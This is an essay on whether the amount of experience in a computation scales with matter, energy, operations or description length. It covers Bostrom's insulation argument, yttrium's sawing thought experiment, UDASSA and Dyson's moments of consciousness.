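# Physical measures of how much experience a computation contains

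## What it means to put a number on experience

If a computer can have experiences, then one program can produce them on very different machines, and philosophers disagree about whether each machine would contain the same amount of experience. Suppose a program produces a minute of toothache. One engineer runs it on a Turing machine made of Lego, a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules and can run any program, given enough tape and time. Another runs it on a machine whose moving parts are single atoms. Both machines go through every step of the program, but the Lego machine contains far more matter and needs far more energy to finish. The disagreement is about whether it also contains more pain.

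Brian Tomasik, writing on Reducing Suffering, compares a Lego machine with an atomic one and leans towards counting them roughly equally, because a robot wired to either would behave identically. Other people have proposed that the amount of experience grows with the machine's matter, the energy it uses, the operations it performs, the number of neurons it is equivalent to, or the complexity of its causal structure. Forecasts of machine welfare already rely on such proposals. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, adopt the working assumption that digital minds will be as energy-efficient as humans at producing consciousness. This makes sense only if consciousness comes in amounts that can be divided by energy.

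### Four things that can vary

"More pain" can mean more sufferers, pain that feels worse, or pain that lasts longer. Counting sufferers is easy with people but hard with software. Shiller (2026) points out in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that one model on one cluster of chips might hold the conversations of a hundred virtual friends, and he settles for counting the friends as their users see them. Pain that feels worse differs in intensity, and the sufferer notices the difference. Duration can be measured by the clock or, as Mogensen considers in *Welfare and felt duration*, by the sufferer's own sense of time.

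In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), the economist Francis Edgeworth defined the greatest possible happiness as the greatest possible value of ∫∫∫ dn dt dp, where n is the number of people enjoying themselves, t is time and p is the degree of pleasure, measured in steps just large enough to perceive.

*Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006) argues that a computation can contain a fractional amount of experience. The argument uses a computer with unreliable parts. Each AND-gate should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1, but it gives the correct output with a probability of only 99%. Such a machine would usually go wrong, but on a lucky run every gate gives the right output, and the machine passes through exactly the same states as a reliable computer running a conscious program. If the gates are made gradually less reliable, lucky runs still produce those states, but eventually the outputs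 don't depend on the inputs at all. The machine is then no longer running the program and matches its states only by chance. Bostrom finds it implausible that all the experience disappears at some exact degree of reliability. He also argues that it can't disappear piece by piece, because the gates become less reliable in every part of the program equally. He concludes that the quantity of experience shrinks smoothly while its quality stays the same, so that a machine might contain, say, 0.85 of a mind.

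Bostrom argues that 0.3 of a pain can feel just like a whole one and still be less pain, in the same sense that there is less pain when one person has a toothache than when two people have identical toothaches. The subject of a fractional pain cannot detect the fraction, just as neither of the two people can tell from the inside that the other exists.

Assigning fractional amounts of experience requires the premise that experience does not switch off at a sharp threshold. Someone who accepts such thresholds can reject fractions, and someone else may say it is indeterminate whether the half-reliable machine runs the program. Bostrom would treat the fraction as a way to refine a concept that is too imprecise for such cases. Whole-number amounts require only that a second brain in the same painful state adds a second pain. Denying this has the ugly consequence that copying a brain in agony would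 do no harm.

The *amount of experience* is how much experience of a given quality a system contains over a given time. Bostrom considers calling this amount "intensity" but warns that the word is misleading, because a more intense pain feels different, while a larger amount of the same pain does not.

### Programs, machines and a formula

A *computation* is a sequence of states in which a rule, called the program, determines each state from the previous one and any input. To *implement* a program, a physical system must have states that can be paired with the program's states so that the physics carries the system through the states the program prescribes. Most philosophers also require that the system would have gone on correctly if the inputs had been different. Without such a constraint, a sufficiently contrived pairing lets a rock or a bucket of water implement nearly any program. *Mind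 and Value*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, lists this threat as "extreme pancomputationalism".

An *extensive quantity* is one whose value for a whole is the sum of the values for its parts. Mass is extensive, since two one-kilogram bricks together weigh two kilograms, but temperature is not. A *physical measure* of experience is a rule that takes a physical description of a machine over an interval and returns an amount of experience. For example, one physical measure, though perhaps a bad one, multiplies the machine's mass by the length of the interval.

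The amount enters welfare through a simple formula. Cut time into short intervals and write

W = Σₜ vₜ × sₜ × Aₜ

where v is the valence of the experience in interval t (+1 if it is pleasant, −1 if unpleasant, 0 if neither), s is its felt intensity, and A is the amount that the system contains in that interval. Let one unit of A be what an ordinary human brain contains in a second. A minute of toothache at intensity 4 then comes to −1 × 4 × 60 = −240. On a machine that contains only 0.3 units a second, the same minute comes to −72, and the sufferer would describe both in the same words.

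The formula assumes that felt intensity can be multiplied, though Edgeworth conceded that it was "open to question" whether one pleasure's degree could be a multiple of another's. This matters less than it seems for comparing machines. If two machines run the same conscious program and the experience has the same quality on both, then v and s are equal and cancel, so the ratio of welfare equals the ratio of the amounts of experience.

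Tomasik separates the physical size of a mind (its mass, volume or number of atoms) from its algorithmic size, which depends on the steps it carries out. In animals the two roughly correlate. The Lego machine and the atomic machine run the same program, so they have the same algorithmic size despite their very different physical sizes. Tomasik thinks that most people care about the algorithm.

Tomasik also recognizes that using algorithmic size leaves a problem unsolved, because two minds might do the same things but one much less efficiently. To sort a million items, bubblesort can need about 500 billion comparisons, while quicksort typically needs tens of millions. He doubts that an inefficient brain should count for more in direct proportion to its extra steps. Bubblesort and quicksort are different programs with the same output, so anyone who holds that only the program counts still has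 to specify the level of detail at which two programs are the same.

### Four tests for a measure

A measure of experience is *hardware-invariant* if it gives the same amount when engineers move a program to a machine made of different materials. Someone who thinks the material affects experience would expect the amount to change, so failing this test does not refute a measure. But that person must accept that the amount of experience can change without the subject, or anyone talking to the subject, being able to detect it.

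A measure of experience should also add up across separate machines. If two computers in sealed rooms each contain an hour of a certain experience, the pair should contain two hours of it. Mass and energy are extensive, meaning that they add up in this way. A score for how tightly a system's parts are integrated need not, and its defenders have to explain how to combine the scores of unconnected systems.

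A good measure of experience should presumably also ignore idle parts, such as a lead block bolted to the computer's case or extra memory that the program never uses on this run, because adding them changes nothing in the run. The memory is a harder case than the lead block because the program might have used it with a different input, and what the machine would have done with other inputs helps determine which program it implements.

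The last test is whether the amount depends on an arbitrary choice of description. For example, a gate that outputs a high voltage only when both its inputs are high is an AND-gate if high voltage represents 1. If high voltage represents 0, the same device is an OR-gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. In another essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik raises this indeterminacy as a problem for functionalism, the view that a system's functional organisation determines its mental states. He suggests that one could weigh the interpretations by their simplicity, their reliability and how well they hold up under different inputs. The silliest interpretations would then have almost no effect, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

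### Energy, operations and the Landauer limit

A joule is a unit of energy, roughly what it takes to lift an apple by a metre. A watt is one joule per second. An operation is one elementary step of computation, and what counts as elementary is partly up to the person counting. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, defines an operation as a mapping from inputs to outputs that the analysis at hand treats as basic. He counts floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications of numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Each of these takes many simpler steps in logic gates, so counting gate switches for the same run would give a far higher number.

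In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit, which means forcing a two-state memory into one chosen state whatever it held before, must release at least kT ln 2 of heat into the surroundings. Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this *Landauer limit* is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and present computers use about a billion times more, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025). Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto tested the limit in *Information and thermodynamics* (2015), using as a one-bit memory a single microscopic particle that could sit in either of two adjacent traps. The more slowly they erased the bit, the closer the average heat came to Landauer's value.

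The limit applies only to erasing information, not to all computation. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle release almost no heat, though Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that practical devices always release some.

### Three stylised machines

Three imaginary machines make the proposals easier to compare. Each runs the same human-like program at 10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second.

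| Machine | Mass | Power | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain (86 billion neurons) | 1.4 kg | 20 W | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ J |
| Chip machine | 3 kg | 1,000 W | 10⁻¹² J |
| Limit machine | 3 kg | about 0.003 W | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ J |

The chip machine represents ordinary digital hardware. The limit machine has the same mass but works at the Landauer limit, with 1,000 bit erasures per operation. At 10¹⁵ operations per second and 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure, it uses 3 milliwatts. A measure based on mass gives both machines the same value, although the chip machine uses more than 300,000 times as much power.

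The figure of 1,000 erasures is a round number and rather high. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the loss at between N and N log N bits for numbers stored with N bits of precision, or 32 to 160 bits for 32-bit numbers. Carlsmith's own summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), implies about 700 erasures for current multiplier circuit designs. Nobody has built anything like the limit machine. It would have to erase 10¹⁸ bits a second while handling each one slowly enough to stay near the limit, so it would need to perform an enormous number of erasures in parallel.

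The least certain number is the brain's 10¹⁵ operations a second. Carlsmith starts from about 10¹¹ neurons, each firing 0.1 to 1 times a second, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons. Together these give 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals arriving at synapses each second. He allows 1 to 100 floating-point operations per signal, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thinks 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. *Scenarios and branch points* puts the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts, twenty times as many per joule as in the table. In a worked example, Shiller allows 10¹⁸ operations for one subjective second of a digital mind.

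Carlsmith was also asking what would suffice for a computer to perform the brain's tasks. He did not claim that the brain itself carries out floating-point operations. He compares asking for the brain's "equivalent" in operations to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. One can say how many bricks would make a bridge that does the same job, but the steel bridge still contains no bricks. Crediting the brain with 10¹⁵ operations a second is therefore an idealisation, and it favours any measure that counts operations because it guarantees that the three machines score equally.

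We also assume that the program is conscious on all three machines. Bostrom similarly assumes that a powerful enough digital computer running a suitable program would have experiences, but the Global Priorities Institute treats it as an open question whether consciousness needs something like the biochemistry of neurons. If it does, the chip machine and the limit machine contain no experience to measure.

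## The view that experience scales with the amount of matter

The simplest physical measure is the machine's mass multiplied by its running time. By this measure, the chip machine and the limit machine both contain about 2.1 times as much toothache per second as the brain, because they are 2.1 times as heavy. A *thick machine*, a computer built from much more matter than its program needs, contains even more.

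Hardly anyone starts out believing that experience scales with the amount of matter. In *Which Computations Do I Care About*, Tomasik thinks that the type of wire, the material of the processors and how densely they are packed don't matter. But two arguments have led people to this view, or close to it. One starts by imagining a computer sawn in half, and the other starts from the number of bits needed to specify a mind's location.

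### Sawing a computer in half

The LessWrong forum user yttrium makes the sawing argument in *Weighting the probability of being a mind*. In it, two computers each run a mind. One mind is about to see a red light and the other a green one. If you know only that you are one of the two, your probability of seeing red seems to be 1/2. If a third computer runs an exact copy of the red-seeing mind, two of the three minds will see red, so the probability seems to be 2/3.

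The trouble starts if the third computer comes from sawing the red one in half. Suppose the red computer consists of ideal wires, resistors, capacitors and transistors, and draws its voltage from outside. Someone slices every part lengthwise, so that the current runs parallel to the cut. A cylindrical resistor becomes two resistors, each with twice the resistance. A capacitor becomes two with half the capacitance each, and a transistor becomes two half-width transistors. With the same connections and the same supply voltage as before, every wire in each half has exactly the voltage that its counterpart had in the whole machine. Only the currents are halved. Each half is therefore a working computer that runs the red-seeing mind by itself. (In yttrium's version the cut happens before anyone switches the machine on, so that nobody's stream of consciousness gets divided along the way.)

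Let P(d) be the probability of seeing red when the halves are a distance d apart. If each computer counts as one mind, P(0) is 1/2, and P is 2/3 once the halves are far enough apart. P has to change somewhere in between, but no distance looks special, and no gradual curve looks more natural than any other. The same puzzle arises for the amount of pain, since if the red machine has a toothache, it is unclear at what distance it becomes two toothaches.

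Yttrium proposes weighting each mind by the amount of matter that computes it, perhaps measured by mass or number of electrons. Suppose both original machines weigh 2 kilograms. Cutting the red-seeing machine produces two 1-kilogram halves, so the total red-seeing mass remains 2 kilograms, equal to the green-seeing mass. P(d) is therefore 1/2 at every distance. Adding another 2-kilogram red-seeing machine would still raise it to 4/6, or 2/3.

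There are other solutions besides scaling experience with the amount of matter. Separate copies might add no experience, or the amount of experience might depend on how separate the halves are. The table shows how much toothache each solution implies, counting the toothache in a 1-kilogram machine with no copies as one unit.

| | 1 kg machine | 2 kg machine, whole | Halves touching, with insulation between | Halves far apart |
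|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies add nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Matter counts | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Separateness counts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Bostrom calls the claim that copies add no experience Unification. He objects that it would make copying a brain in agony harmless. He also argues that if the universe is infinite, as he thinks quite likely, every possible human brain state occurs somewhere by chance. If Unification were true, nobody could then cause any pain, because all of it would already exist. Whether your brain produces experience would also depend on what happens in remote galaxies. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that occurs nowhere else, and stop at 10:34 because a distant brain had already reached the next state.

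Unification also undermines ordinary evidence. Cosmologists measure the temperature of the background radiation as 2.7 kelvin. If that is the true value, some observers in an infinite universe still measure 3.1 by chance, but far more measure 2.7, which is why the measurement is evidence. But if identical experiences count only once, the two readings are about equally common whatever the temperature is, so a reading of 2.7 is little evidence of the true value.

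### Bostrom's sheet of insulation

Bostrom holds that the amount of experience depends on how separate the two halves of a computer are. He imagines a copper-wire computer that is duplicated in stages. It simulates both a mind and its surroundings, so two copies would run identically forever.

In step 1, signals pass along a wire. In step 2, someone imagines a plane running down the middle of the wire, with no current crossing it. In step 3, they slide a thin sheet of insulation in along that plane. In step 4, they cut through the insulation, move the halves far apart and adjust the power supply so that each half has the same current and voltage as the original wire. The same steps work for memory registers and logic gates.

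There is one stream of experience at step 1 and two after step 4. The second stream can't have come from imagining a plane, or from step 4, which only moves apart two conductors that already work independently. Bostrom concludes that it begins when the insulation is added.

The sheet removes a counterfactual link. Before step 3, if something had blocked the upper half of the wire, the current would have flowed around the obstacle through the lower half. Afterwards it can't, and if the halves received different inputs, each would compute its own answer. On this account, the insulated halves are two computers even while they are still touching, so yttrium was looking for the change in the wrong variable.

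The change can also be gradual, in two ways. One is to insulate the machine part by part. At first every gate has a twin, and the outputs of each pair merge before they reach the next pair. Bostrom argues that this adds no experience because a single gate's computation is far too simple to produce any. As the insulated stretches grow longer, some become complex enough to produce experience by themselves. Those fragments of the mind then exist twice, while the rest exists once.

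The other way is to put a leaky sheet through the entire machine. At any moment, each point on the sheet lets a signal across with probability P. The sheet has no effect when P is 1 and fully insulates the halves when P is 0. At values in between, signals usually cross and connect the halves, but on a lucky run none do. Bostrom treats such a run like the lucky run of a computer with unreliable gates, so there might be 1.78 experiences. This produces the curve that the yttrium example couldn't, with leakiness instead of distance on the horizontal axis, though Bostrom gives no formula for it.

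A defender of the matter view can reply that step 3 changes no voltage or current, because no current crossed the plane before the insulation went in. Yet one toothache is supposed to have become two. By the same reasoning, someone could produce a thousand toothaches by sliding 999 sheets of almost weightless insulation into a very thick machine.

That is hard to believe, but the reply proves less than it seems to. Anyone who denies that a bucket of water runs every program already relies on what a system would have done in other circumstances, and Bostrom uses the same facts to count how many times a program is running. The matter view also implies that a technician could halve someone's pain by thinning the wires, without the sufferer ever noticing, which is strange too. Sawing a computer in half refutes only the idea that distance makes two minds out of one. To conclude that experience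 scales with matter, yttrium also needs the premise that insulation makes no difference, which Bostrom has given a reason to reject.

### Which matter does the computing

Commenters on yttrium's post asked which matter should count. One question was whether putting a 1-kilogram rock on top of a 1-kilogram computer makes a 2-kilogram computer. Another was how much of a 100-kilogram computer counts if 1 kilogram of it runs a sentient program and the other 99 play Solitaire. A third was whether a mind gets a billion times bigger if the computer running it broadcasts its state to a billion television screens at every clock tick.

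Yttrium answered that the rock and the screens aren't part of the matter that does the computing. That is surely right, but the view then needs a test for which matter does. Perhaps a part counts if removing it would change the run. This test correctly excludes the rock and the screens, but it also excludes every thin layer of a thick wire, because the rest of the wire would carry the signal without it. The view is supposed to count the extra matter in thick wires.

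Perhaps a part counts if it physically carries the signal. The whole width of the wire would then count, but most of its mass might not, because only about one of a copper atom's 29 electrons is free to move along the wire. Choosing between total mass and moving electrons doesn't affect how two copper computers compare, but it greatly affects how a copper computer compares with a brain, where the signals are mostly ions crossing membranes in salty water.

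The Solitaire case is easy if the two programs run on separate circuits, because only 1 kilogram then counts. An ordinary processor, however, uses the same transistors for both and switches between them many times a second. One could count the whole processor for the fraction of the time it runs the mind, but this would not settle how to count the clock and the power supply, which serve both programs all the time.

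In relativity, measurements of length and duration depend on how the observer is moving. A commenter pointed out that one can reduce this difficulty by using the computer's rest mass and the time that passes for the mind itself, which are the same for all observers.

In response to the rock example, yttrium agreed that weight was probably the wrong quantity and claimed only that the probability of being a mind is *some* extensive physical quantity. The sawing argument can't establish more than this. It rules out the square of the mass, for example, because a 2-kilogram machine would score 4 before the cut and 1 + 1 = 2 after it. But volume satisfies the argument as well as mass does. So does electrical power, since each half runs at the original voltage with half the current and therefore draws half the power.

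### The length of a mind's address

The other argument for the matter view comes from the theory of induction. It relies on UDASSA, the "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, the computer engineer Wei Dai first proposed the idea on a mailing list, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011. The cryptographer Hal Finney did the most to explain it on the list.

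The theory treats an experience as a pattern of information that can be written as a string of bits. *Re: MGA 1* (Finney, 2008) explains that the weight of a pattern is the probability that a universal computer, given a random program, outputs that pattern. If coin flips choose the program, the chance of getting a particular program of L bits is 2⁻ᴸ. The weight of the pattern is the sum of these chances over all the programs that output it. The shortest programs contribute most, so if the shortest has K bits, the weight is roughly 2⁻ᴷ. Under the self-selection assumption, you are more likely to be having an experience with a high weight than one with a low weight.

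Finney thinks that the shortest program for a human experience would simulate a universe with simple laws from a simple beginning, then go to a certain place and time and translate the activity there into the pattern. He once estimated that such a program would be tens of thousands of bits long, whereas the raw data of the neural activity would take billions. A program that used a rock instead of a brain would have to contain the whole pattern itself, because nothing in the rock would help produce it. Rocks therefore contribute almost nothing. This result is attractive because it deals with the threat that everything runs every program, and it does so without requiring an exact definition of implementation.

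A computer's size affects the length of the part of the program that gives its location. In a universe of 1,024 litres, each bit of the address halves the region to search, so it takes ten bits to locate a 1-litre computer and nine to locate a 2-litre one. In general, locating an object of volume v in a universe of volume V takes about log₂(V/v) bits, so doubling v saves one bit. The simulated laws and the translation rules are the same for both computers, so they cancel, and the larger computer has 2⁻⁹/2⁻¹⁰ = 2 times the weight of the smaller.

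If someone saws the 2-litre computer in half, each half needs a ten-bit address, one bit longer than the whole machine's. The two contributions add up to 1/1,024 + 1/1,024 = 1/512, exactly the weight of the whole machine. This argument reaches yttrium's result without having to consider distance, and a commenter on *Weighting the probability of being a mind* made the same point about the extra bit. Strictly speaking, the weight depends on volume rather than mass, so a foam computer would count for as much as a lead one of the same size.

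Paul Almond, a former programmer, reached a similar conclusion in a series of essays on minds and their hardware. He defended it in the comments on steven0461's *Taking Occam Seriously* (2009), which had recommended his work. Almond argues that a mind that is harder to find has less weight, because a smaller share of all possible search procedures would find it. He imagines a simulated mind that encrypts itself a little more at each step. Another commenter suggested that the mind stops existing once the program needed to find it is as long as the mind's own program. Almond replied that it is implausible for a mind of 10²¹ bits to enjoy life while a 10²¹-bit program can find it, then vanish when the search program needs one more bit. He prefers to say that the mind's weight shrinks smoothly and that the mind notices no change.

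Almond also claims that redundancy adds to a mind. On this view, the more redundantly a machine implements you, the more likely it is to be the one causing your experiences. A thick wire is redundant because either half would work alone. Bostrom's circuit of twinned gates is also redundant, but Bostrom, unlike Almond, finds no extra experience in it.

In the same discussion, a commenter called loqi objected that a mind has no location, so if several machines run identical simulations, it makes no sense to ask which one you are in. Almond replied that if you are about to see a red ball in a billion simulations and a blue ball in one, you should expect red. He also doubts that any two runs are really identical, since the same switch might be at 11.964 volts in one machine and 11.985 in another. His example gives a good reason to think that copies count, but it doesn't show that redundancy inside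 one machine counts in the same way, as the view that thicker wires produce more experience requires.

### A factor of a million against emulations

Leuenberger (2021), in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, applies the same method to hardware. A scientist scans your brain, simulates you and the room you are in on a supercomputer, and lets you argue with your double over a video link. Neither of you can tell who is the original. You must choose between a red door and a blue door. If you are the original, you will get a large reward behind the red door and nothing behind the blue one. If you are the simulation, you will die by torture behind the red door and painlessly behind the blue one. To choose, you need to know how likely you are to be the simulation.

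Leuenberger compares the shortest programs that would output your experience in each case. Each program must compute the history of the universe, locate your mind in it, extract your mind's computations from the physical events there, and derive the structure of your experience from those computations. The first and last tasks are the same for both versions of you, and he expects any difference in locating your mind to be small.

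Extracting the computations takes a longer program for the supercomputer than for the brain. In a brain, a program that has picked out the moving electric charges is already close to the activity of the neurons. In the supercomputer, the same step yields only binary currents, which the program must still decode, through layers of software, into numbers that stand for the shapes and voltages of simulated cells. If this decoding adds just 20 bits to the program, you are 2²⁰, or about a million, times more likely to be the original. Software is usually far more complex than 20 bits, so Leuenberger recommends the red door.

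He then treats this ratio as a ratio of amounts of consciousness. If you know only that a thousand people are at place A and ten at place B, you are a hundred times more likely to be at A, and A also contains a hundred times as much consciousness. In the same way, he argues, the emulation is conscious but contains less than a millionth as much consciousness as the brain. He prefers this to saying that the emulation is probably unconscious, because that would leave someone sincerely believing in an experience that didn't exist. Chips whose circuits physically imitate neurons might contain much more consciousness than the emulation, and might even contain more than the brain.

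The figure of 20 bits is an illustration, and Leuenberger accepts that nobody can calculate the true difference yet. Even its sign is uncertain. The decoder doesn't have to contain the emulator's software, which is already in the simulated universe. It only has to find the numbers that the software has stored. This may be easier in computer memory, which is more orderly than brain tissue, where the decoder must separate the relevant signals from a great deal of chemistry.

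If he is right, though, size hardly matters. The chip machine is about twice as heavy as the brain, so at equal density its address is one bit shorter. To make up for 20 bits, an emulation would need a computer with a million times the brain's volume, which would weigh about 1,500 tonnes at the brain's density.

The method also gives odd results for small minds. Leuenberger notes that writing out the experience of an animal with very few neurons might take fewer bits than describing a universe and a location. The shortest program would then simply print the experience, and the animal's body, or any machine running its mind, would contribute almost nothing to the weight.

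### Slow machines, recordings and other addresses

An address has to give a time as well as a place, so a longer experience is easier to find. If a computer runs the toothache program at a tenth of the speed, each moment of the toothache lasts ten times as long, which shortens the address by about 3.3 bits and multiplies the weight by ten. Weighting by mass and clock time gives the same factor, and a commenter on yttrium's post pointed out that anyone who weights by matter should also expect to be a slow mind. The Lego machine would get more weight than the atomic one because it is both larger and slower.

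Finney concluded that a stored recording of a brain's activity might count for vastly more than the living brain, because the recording persists and the program that locates it can specify the time less precisely. If someone keeps a recording of one second of toothache for a century, the address is about 32 bits shorter, and the weight of that second is about three billion times greater. Finney accepted this, provided that a simple program could recover the logical relationships from the recording. But a recording doesn't compute anything. Yttrium excluded the television screens for that reason, and Finney's measure would include them again.

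These results all assume that the program locates the computer by plain coordinates. It might instead find the computer at an early stage and then follow it. Suppose technicians will shave a 2-kilogram computer down to 1 kilogram if a fair coin lands heads. If the program uses coordinates, twice as many addresses lead to the mind after tails as after heads, so the mind should expect tails with odds of two to one. A program that follows the computer needs almost no extra information when the computer loses a layer, so the odds stay even and the extra thickness does not increase the amount of experience.

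If the computer splits in two, such a program needs one more bit to specify which half to follow, and each half gets half the weight. The total stays constant, as yttrium wanted, but two identical thin machines can have different weights because one of them used to be part of a thick machine. The amount of experience would then depend on a machine's history as well as its present physical state.

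Other ways of addressing a computer give different results. One commenter on yttrium's post observed that if the program has to list the particles that make up the computer, a bigger computer takes more bits to specify. If the program instead numbered all the computers in the universe and picked one from the list, their size would make no difference. The weight depends mainly on whichever program is shortest. Nobody knows which program that is, and no general procedure can find the shortest program for a given output.

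Lengths also depend on the programming language. Changing the language changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. For most purposes this doesn't matter, but a translator could easily take hundreds of bits, and the argument for doubling depends on a difference of a single bit. At best, description length gives a measure of experience that nobody can calculate. In practice people guess at the shortest program, and whether the amount of matter affects the result depends on their guess.

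Dai had given up the theory by 2007, for reasons he later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. There are infinitely many universal computers, each with its own set of weights, and he couldn't see what would make any one of them right. He also saw no reason to assume that everything that exists is computable.

Dai's other argument uses a bet. A mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer and throws a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he immediately makes 90 copies of you. You then guess whether it landed on 0. All the copies give the same answer, and your family gets money if it is right. There are 91 of you if the die shows 0 and one of you for each of the nine other results, so the probability of 0 seems to be 91/100 under the theory. Dai would still answer "no", because that answer helps his family in nine cases out of ten. He concluded that the weight of the outcomes he cares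 about is what matters, and that such weights can simply express how much he cares.

One reader replied that the theory might not imply 91/100. If the program has to specify which copy, it needs about 6.5 extra bits, and the 91 copies together have no more weight than one person would. The probability of 0 is then one in ten again. So the matter view's assumption that copies add up depends on the kind of address.

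A critic had put a similar bet to yttrium. A machine built to maximize paperclips runs on either a 1-kilogram or a 2-kilogram computer, depending on a coin toss, and doesn't know which. Option A produces five paperclips if the computer weighs 1 kilogram, and option B produces four if it weighs 2. The machine should choose A, as if the weight made no difference. Yttrium answered that a machine that cared about paperclips *as experienced* should choose B, because the heavier computer would contain more of the experience. The critic replied that a machine can be built to care about mass, or about mass squared, and will bet accordingly. The critic is right, so bets of this kind can't settle the matter for either side. Dai's bet pays his family once however many copies there are, so it leaves open whether 90 more copies with toothache would mean 90 more toothaches.

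## The view that experience scales with the energy used

Yttrium's sawing argument works for energy as well as for matter, and energy has some advantages. A computer that is switched off keeps its mass but uses no energy, and presumably it has no experience. Storing a recording of a second of pain for a century also uses no energy, so it adds no experience, whereas Finney's weighting multiplied the pain by three billion. Speed matters less too, since a machine that takes ten times as long at a tenth of the power uses the same energy. An engineer can also measure the energy without deciding whether a high voltage represents 1 or 0.

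Some theorists also connect consciousness directly with heat. *A Non-equilibrium Thermodynamic Framework of Consciousness* (Ganesh, 2020) proposes two thermodynamic conditions that any conscious system must meet. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) rejects the view that running the right program is enough for consciousness, arguing that a system's causal power needs a physical basis that sustains it against dissipation, the loss of useful energy as heat. Both proposals set physical requirements for consciousness, but neither implies that more heat means more experience.

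### Energy held, heat released and entropy produced

A computer "uses" a joule of electrical energy by turning it into a joule of heat. The energy used is different from the energy the machine holds and from the entropy it produces, which is the heat divided by the absolute temperature at which the machine releases it. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in, given its large-scale properties. One bit of entropy is k ln 2, or about 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and each extra bit doubles the number of arrangements.

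For the three stylised machines at 300 kelvin, the quantities come out like this:

| Machine | Energy held | Heat per second | Entropy per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ J | 20 J | 7 × 10²¹ bits |
| Chip machine | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ J | 1,000 J | 3.5 × 10²³ bits |
| Limit machine | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ J | 0.003 J | 10¹⁸ bits |

Almost all the energy a machine holds is its mass times the speed of light squared, so a measure based on that energy is the matter view again. Tegmark (2015), in *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's result that a system with energy E can perform at most 4E/h elementary operations a second, where h is Planck's constant. For the brain this is about 8 × 10⁵⁰. But Tegmark notes that the best computers of the time fell short of the bound by about 38 orders of magnitude, partly because most of their energy was rest mass that they did not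 use for computing. The energy held limits how much an object could compute, and this limit is the same for a brick and a computer of equal weight.

Heat and entropy are harder to choose between because they give the same rankings and ratios when every machine runs at the same temperature. If one machine is colder than another, the ratios differ and the rankings can too.

### Dyson's moments of consciousness

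In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson asked how long life could last in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, restate his scheme before attacking it. Dyson assumed that what matters for consciousness is a creature's structure and not its material. He then imagined copying a creature state by state while dividing every energy in it by 100, and also dividing the temperature of its surroundings by 100. In quantum mechanics the energies of a system set the pace at which it changes, so everything in the copy takes 100 times as long. Dyson's hypothesis is that the copy is alive and has exactly the same experiences, only more slowly. (Chilling an ordinary person to 3 kelvin would just kill them. The copy has to be built for the cold.)

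If a moment of consciousness takes one second at 300 kelvin, it takes 100 seconds at 3 kelvin. Dyson therefore measured a creature's life in subjective time,

u = f ∫ T dt

where T is the creature's temperature and f is 1/300 per kelvin per second, so that u counts moments.

Each moment produces a fixed amount of entropy, which Dyson called Q. A human gives off about 200 watts at 300 kelvin, so a one-second moment produces 200/300 = 0.67 joules per kelvin. Dividing by k ln 2 gives about 7 × 10²² bits, or roughly 10²³. The energy that a moment needs is then

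E = Q kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, the energy is 10²³ × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 290 joules. At 3 kelvin, it is 2.9 joules. The creature also spreads this energy over 100 seconds, so its power falls by a factor of 10,000.

The cold creature's moment would contain a hundredth as much experience as the warm one's if experience scaled with heat, but the same amount if it scaled with entropy. Someone who accepts Dyson's hypothesis and thinks that identical moments should count equally should therefore choose entropy as the measure.

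The difference becomes extreme in Dyson's plan for living forever. The rate at which a creature can radiate heat falls as T³, but its metabolism falls only as T², so below some temperature it can't get rid of its heat fast enough. Dyson suggested that it hibernate and go on radiating while it sleeps. Suppose the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake both fall in proportion to t⁻⁰·⁴. The number of moments then grows as the integral of t⁻⁰·⁸, which is infinite, while the total heat grows as the integral of t⁻¹·², which is finite. The creature therefore lives through infinitely many moments on a finite store of energy. By the heat measure, an endless toothache would contain a finite amount of pain, with less in each moment than in the one before. The total entropy, however, grows without limit, in proportion to the number of moments.

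Krauss and Starkman accept the scaling hypothesis for the sake of argument but deny that life could go on forever. If a cosmological constant, a fixed energy density of empty space, drives the universe's expansion, there is a minimum temperature, so the energy used per moment can't keep falling. A hibernating creature also needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break. Dyson replied in *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001) that they were right about digital life, whose separate states stay a fixed energy apart however cold it gets, but that analog life might survive. His example was a cloud of dust grains, which gains new states as it spreads out. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) notes that Dyson's scenario fails if the expansion continues to accelerate. The dispute is about how many moments of experience are possible, and a limit on that number wouldn't mean that a cold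 moment contains less experience than a warm one.

Dyson counted moments and did not propose a measure of how much experience each one contains. For creatures of one design, the number of moments is the entropy they produce divided by Q, the entropy produced per moment, so entropy works as a measure of experience. Comparing different designs requires the further assumption that a moment producing twice the entropy contains twice as much experience. Dyson's subjective time doesn't include this assumption, because it counts one moment per Q for every creature, even if one has twice the Q of another.

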